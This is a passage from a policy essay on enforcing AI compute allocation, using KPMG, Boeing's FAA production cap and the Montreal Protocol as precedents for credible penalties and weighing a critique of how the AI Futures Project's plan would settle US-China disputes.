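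Regulators tend to hold back from severe penalties when only a few companies are left. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms remained. In 2005, prosecutors let one of them, KPMG, pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because they feared losing another large firm.

A developer has little reason to fear revocation if it expects officials not to go through with it. If Alder thinks it has a 2% chance of losing all 50 units, its expected loss is 1 unit. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of losing 5 units, its expected loss is 4 units. The smaller penalty therefore deters more, as long as officials impose it.

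Boeing is an encouraging precedent. Both airlines and the military depend on it, yet the Federal Aviation Administration held it to a safety condition for 21 months by limiting its growth. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency let the factory stay open but barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the planes a month until the agency was satisfied with their quality. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing was building fewer than 38 a month for much of that time, so the limit constrained it less than it might seem.

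An allocator could make its threats to cut shares more believable by putting military work in a separate reserve, so that cutting Alder's commercial share would not interrupt that work. The law could also make small cuts automatic unless the allocator published its reasons for waiving them, so that officials would have to justify being lenient as well as being strict.

### Rules that bind governments

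A government might also be reluctant to withdraw compute because a rival country would not do the same. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor compute and regulate companies, but hardly explains how they would settle disagreements with each other. The plan's final threat is that the United States and China could destroy each other's compute. In its scenario, when the two countries disagree about a risky training method in 2031, their presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban.

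The critic doubts that either country would expose its economy to its main rival without knowing what would trigger the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, radar shows clearly when missiles are in the air, but the evidence that AI had become dangerous might be a panel of experts who disagreed. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. He said that even a loose arrangement with open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present, and he invited the critic to propose something better.

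The American cap on refrigerants matches an international one under the Montreal Protocol, which has a procedure for countries that miss their targets. A committee reviews the case, and the members can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. A compute treaty could start with a similar procedure and add a fixed penalty, like the EPA's, for a country that exceeded its allowance.

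The critic expects China to dislike any decision procedure that suits the United States, especially its rule for who casts the deciding vote. A formula would leave less to vote on, but both countries would still have to trust the same meters, and a formula for counting compute would not settle whether a training method was safe.
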